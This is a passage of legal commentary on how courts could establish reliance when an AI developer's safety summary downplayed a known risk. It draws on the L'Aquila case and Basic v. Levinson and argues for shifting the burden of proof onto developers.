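At L'Aquila, judges could ask whether a victim had heard De Bernardinis and then stayed indoors. The hospital patients in the hypothetical case never read the summary, did not choose the model and could have done nothing about it. If the law requires victims themselves to have relied on the statement, the patients' families could not win.

A court could instead consider whether the people who did have a choice relied on the statement. The hospitals could have bought backup systems, and the official could have told them to. Their emails and minutes would show what they had considered. Suppose the official had ordered extra backups before three earlier releases, each time because a developer had reported a 1% risk. If the official ordered none this time, that would be good evidence that the word "safe" made the difference. The families would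 still have to show that the backups would probably have saved the patients. The company could also argue that the criminals would otherwise have used a competitor's model.

Legislators could also shift the burden of proof. In *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court allowed judges to presume, unless the company shows otherwise, that investors relied on its public statements, because share prices reflect them. Under a similar rule for AI, courts would presume that regulators and hospitals relied on a developer's safety summary. The developer would then have to prove that the regulators and hospitals would have done nothing even if they had known about the 1%. This seems fair because the developer created the uncertainty about what they would have done.
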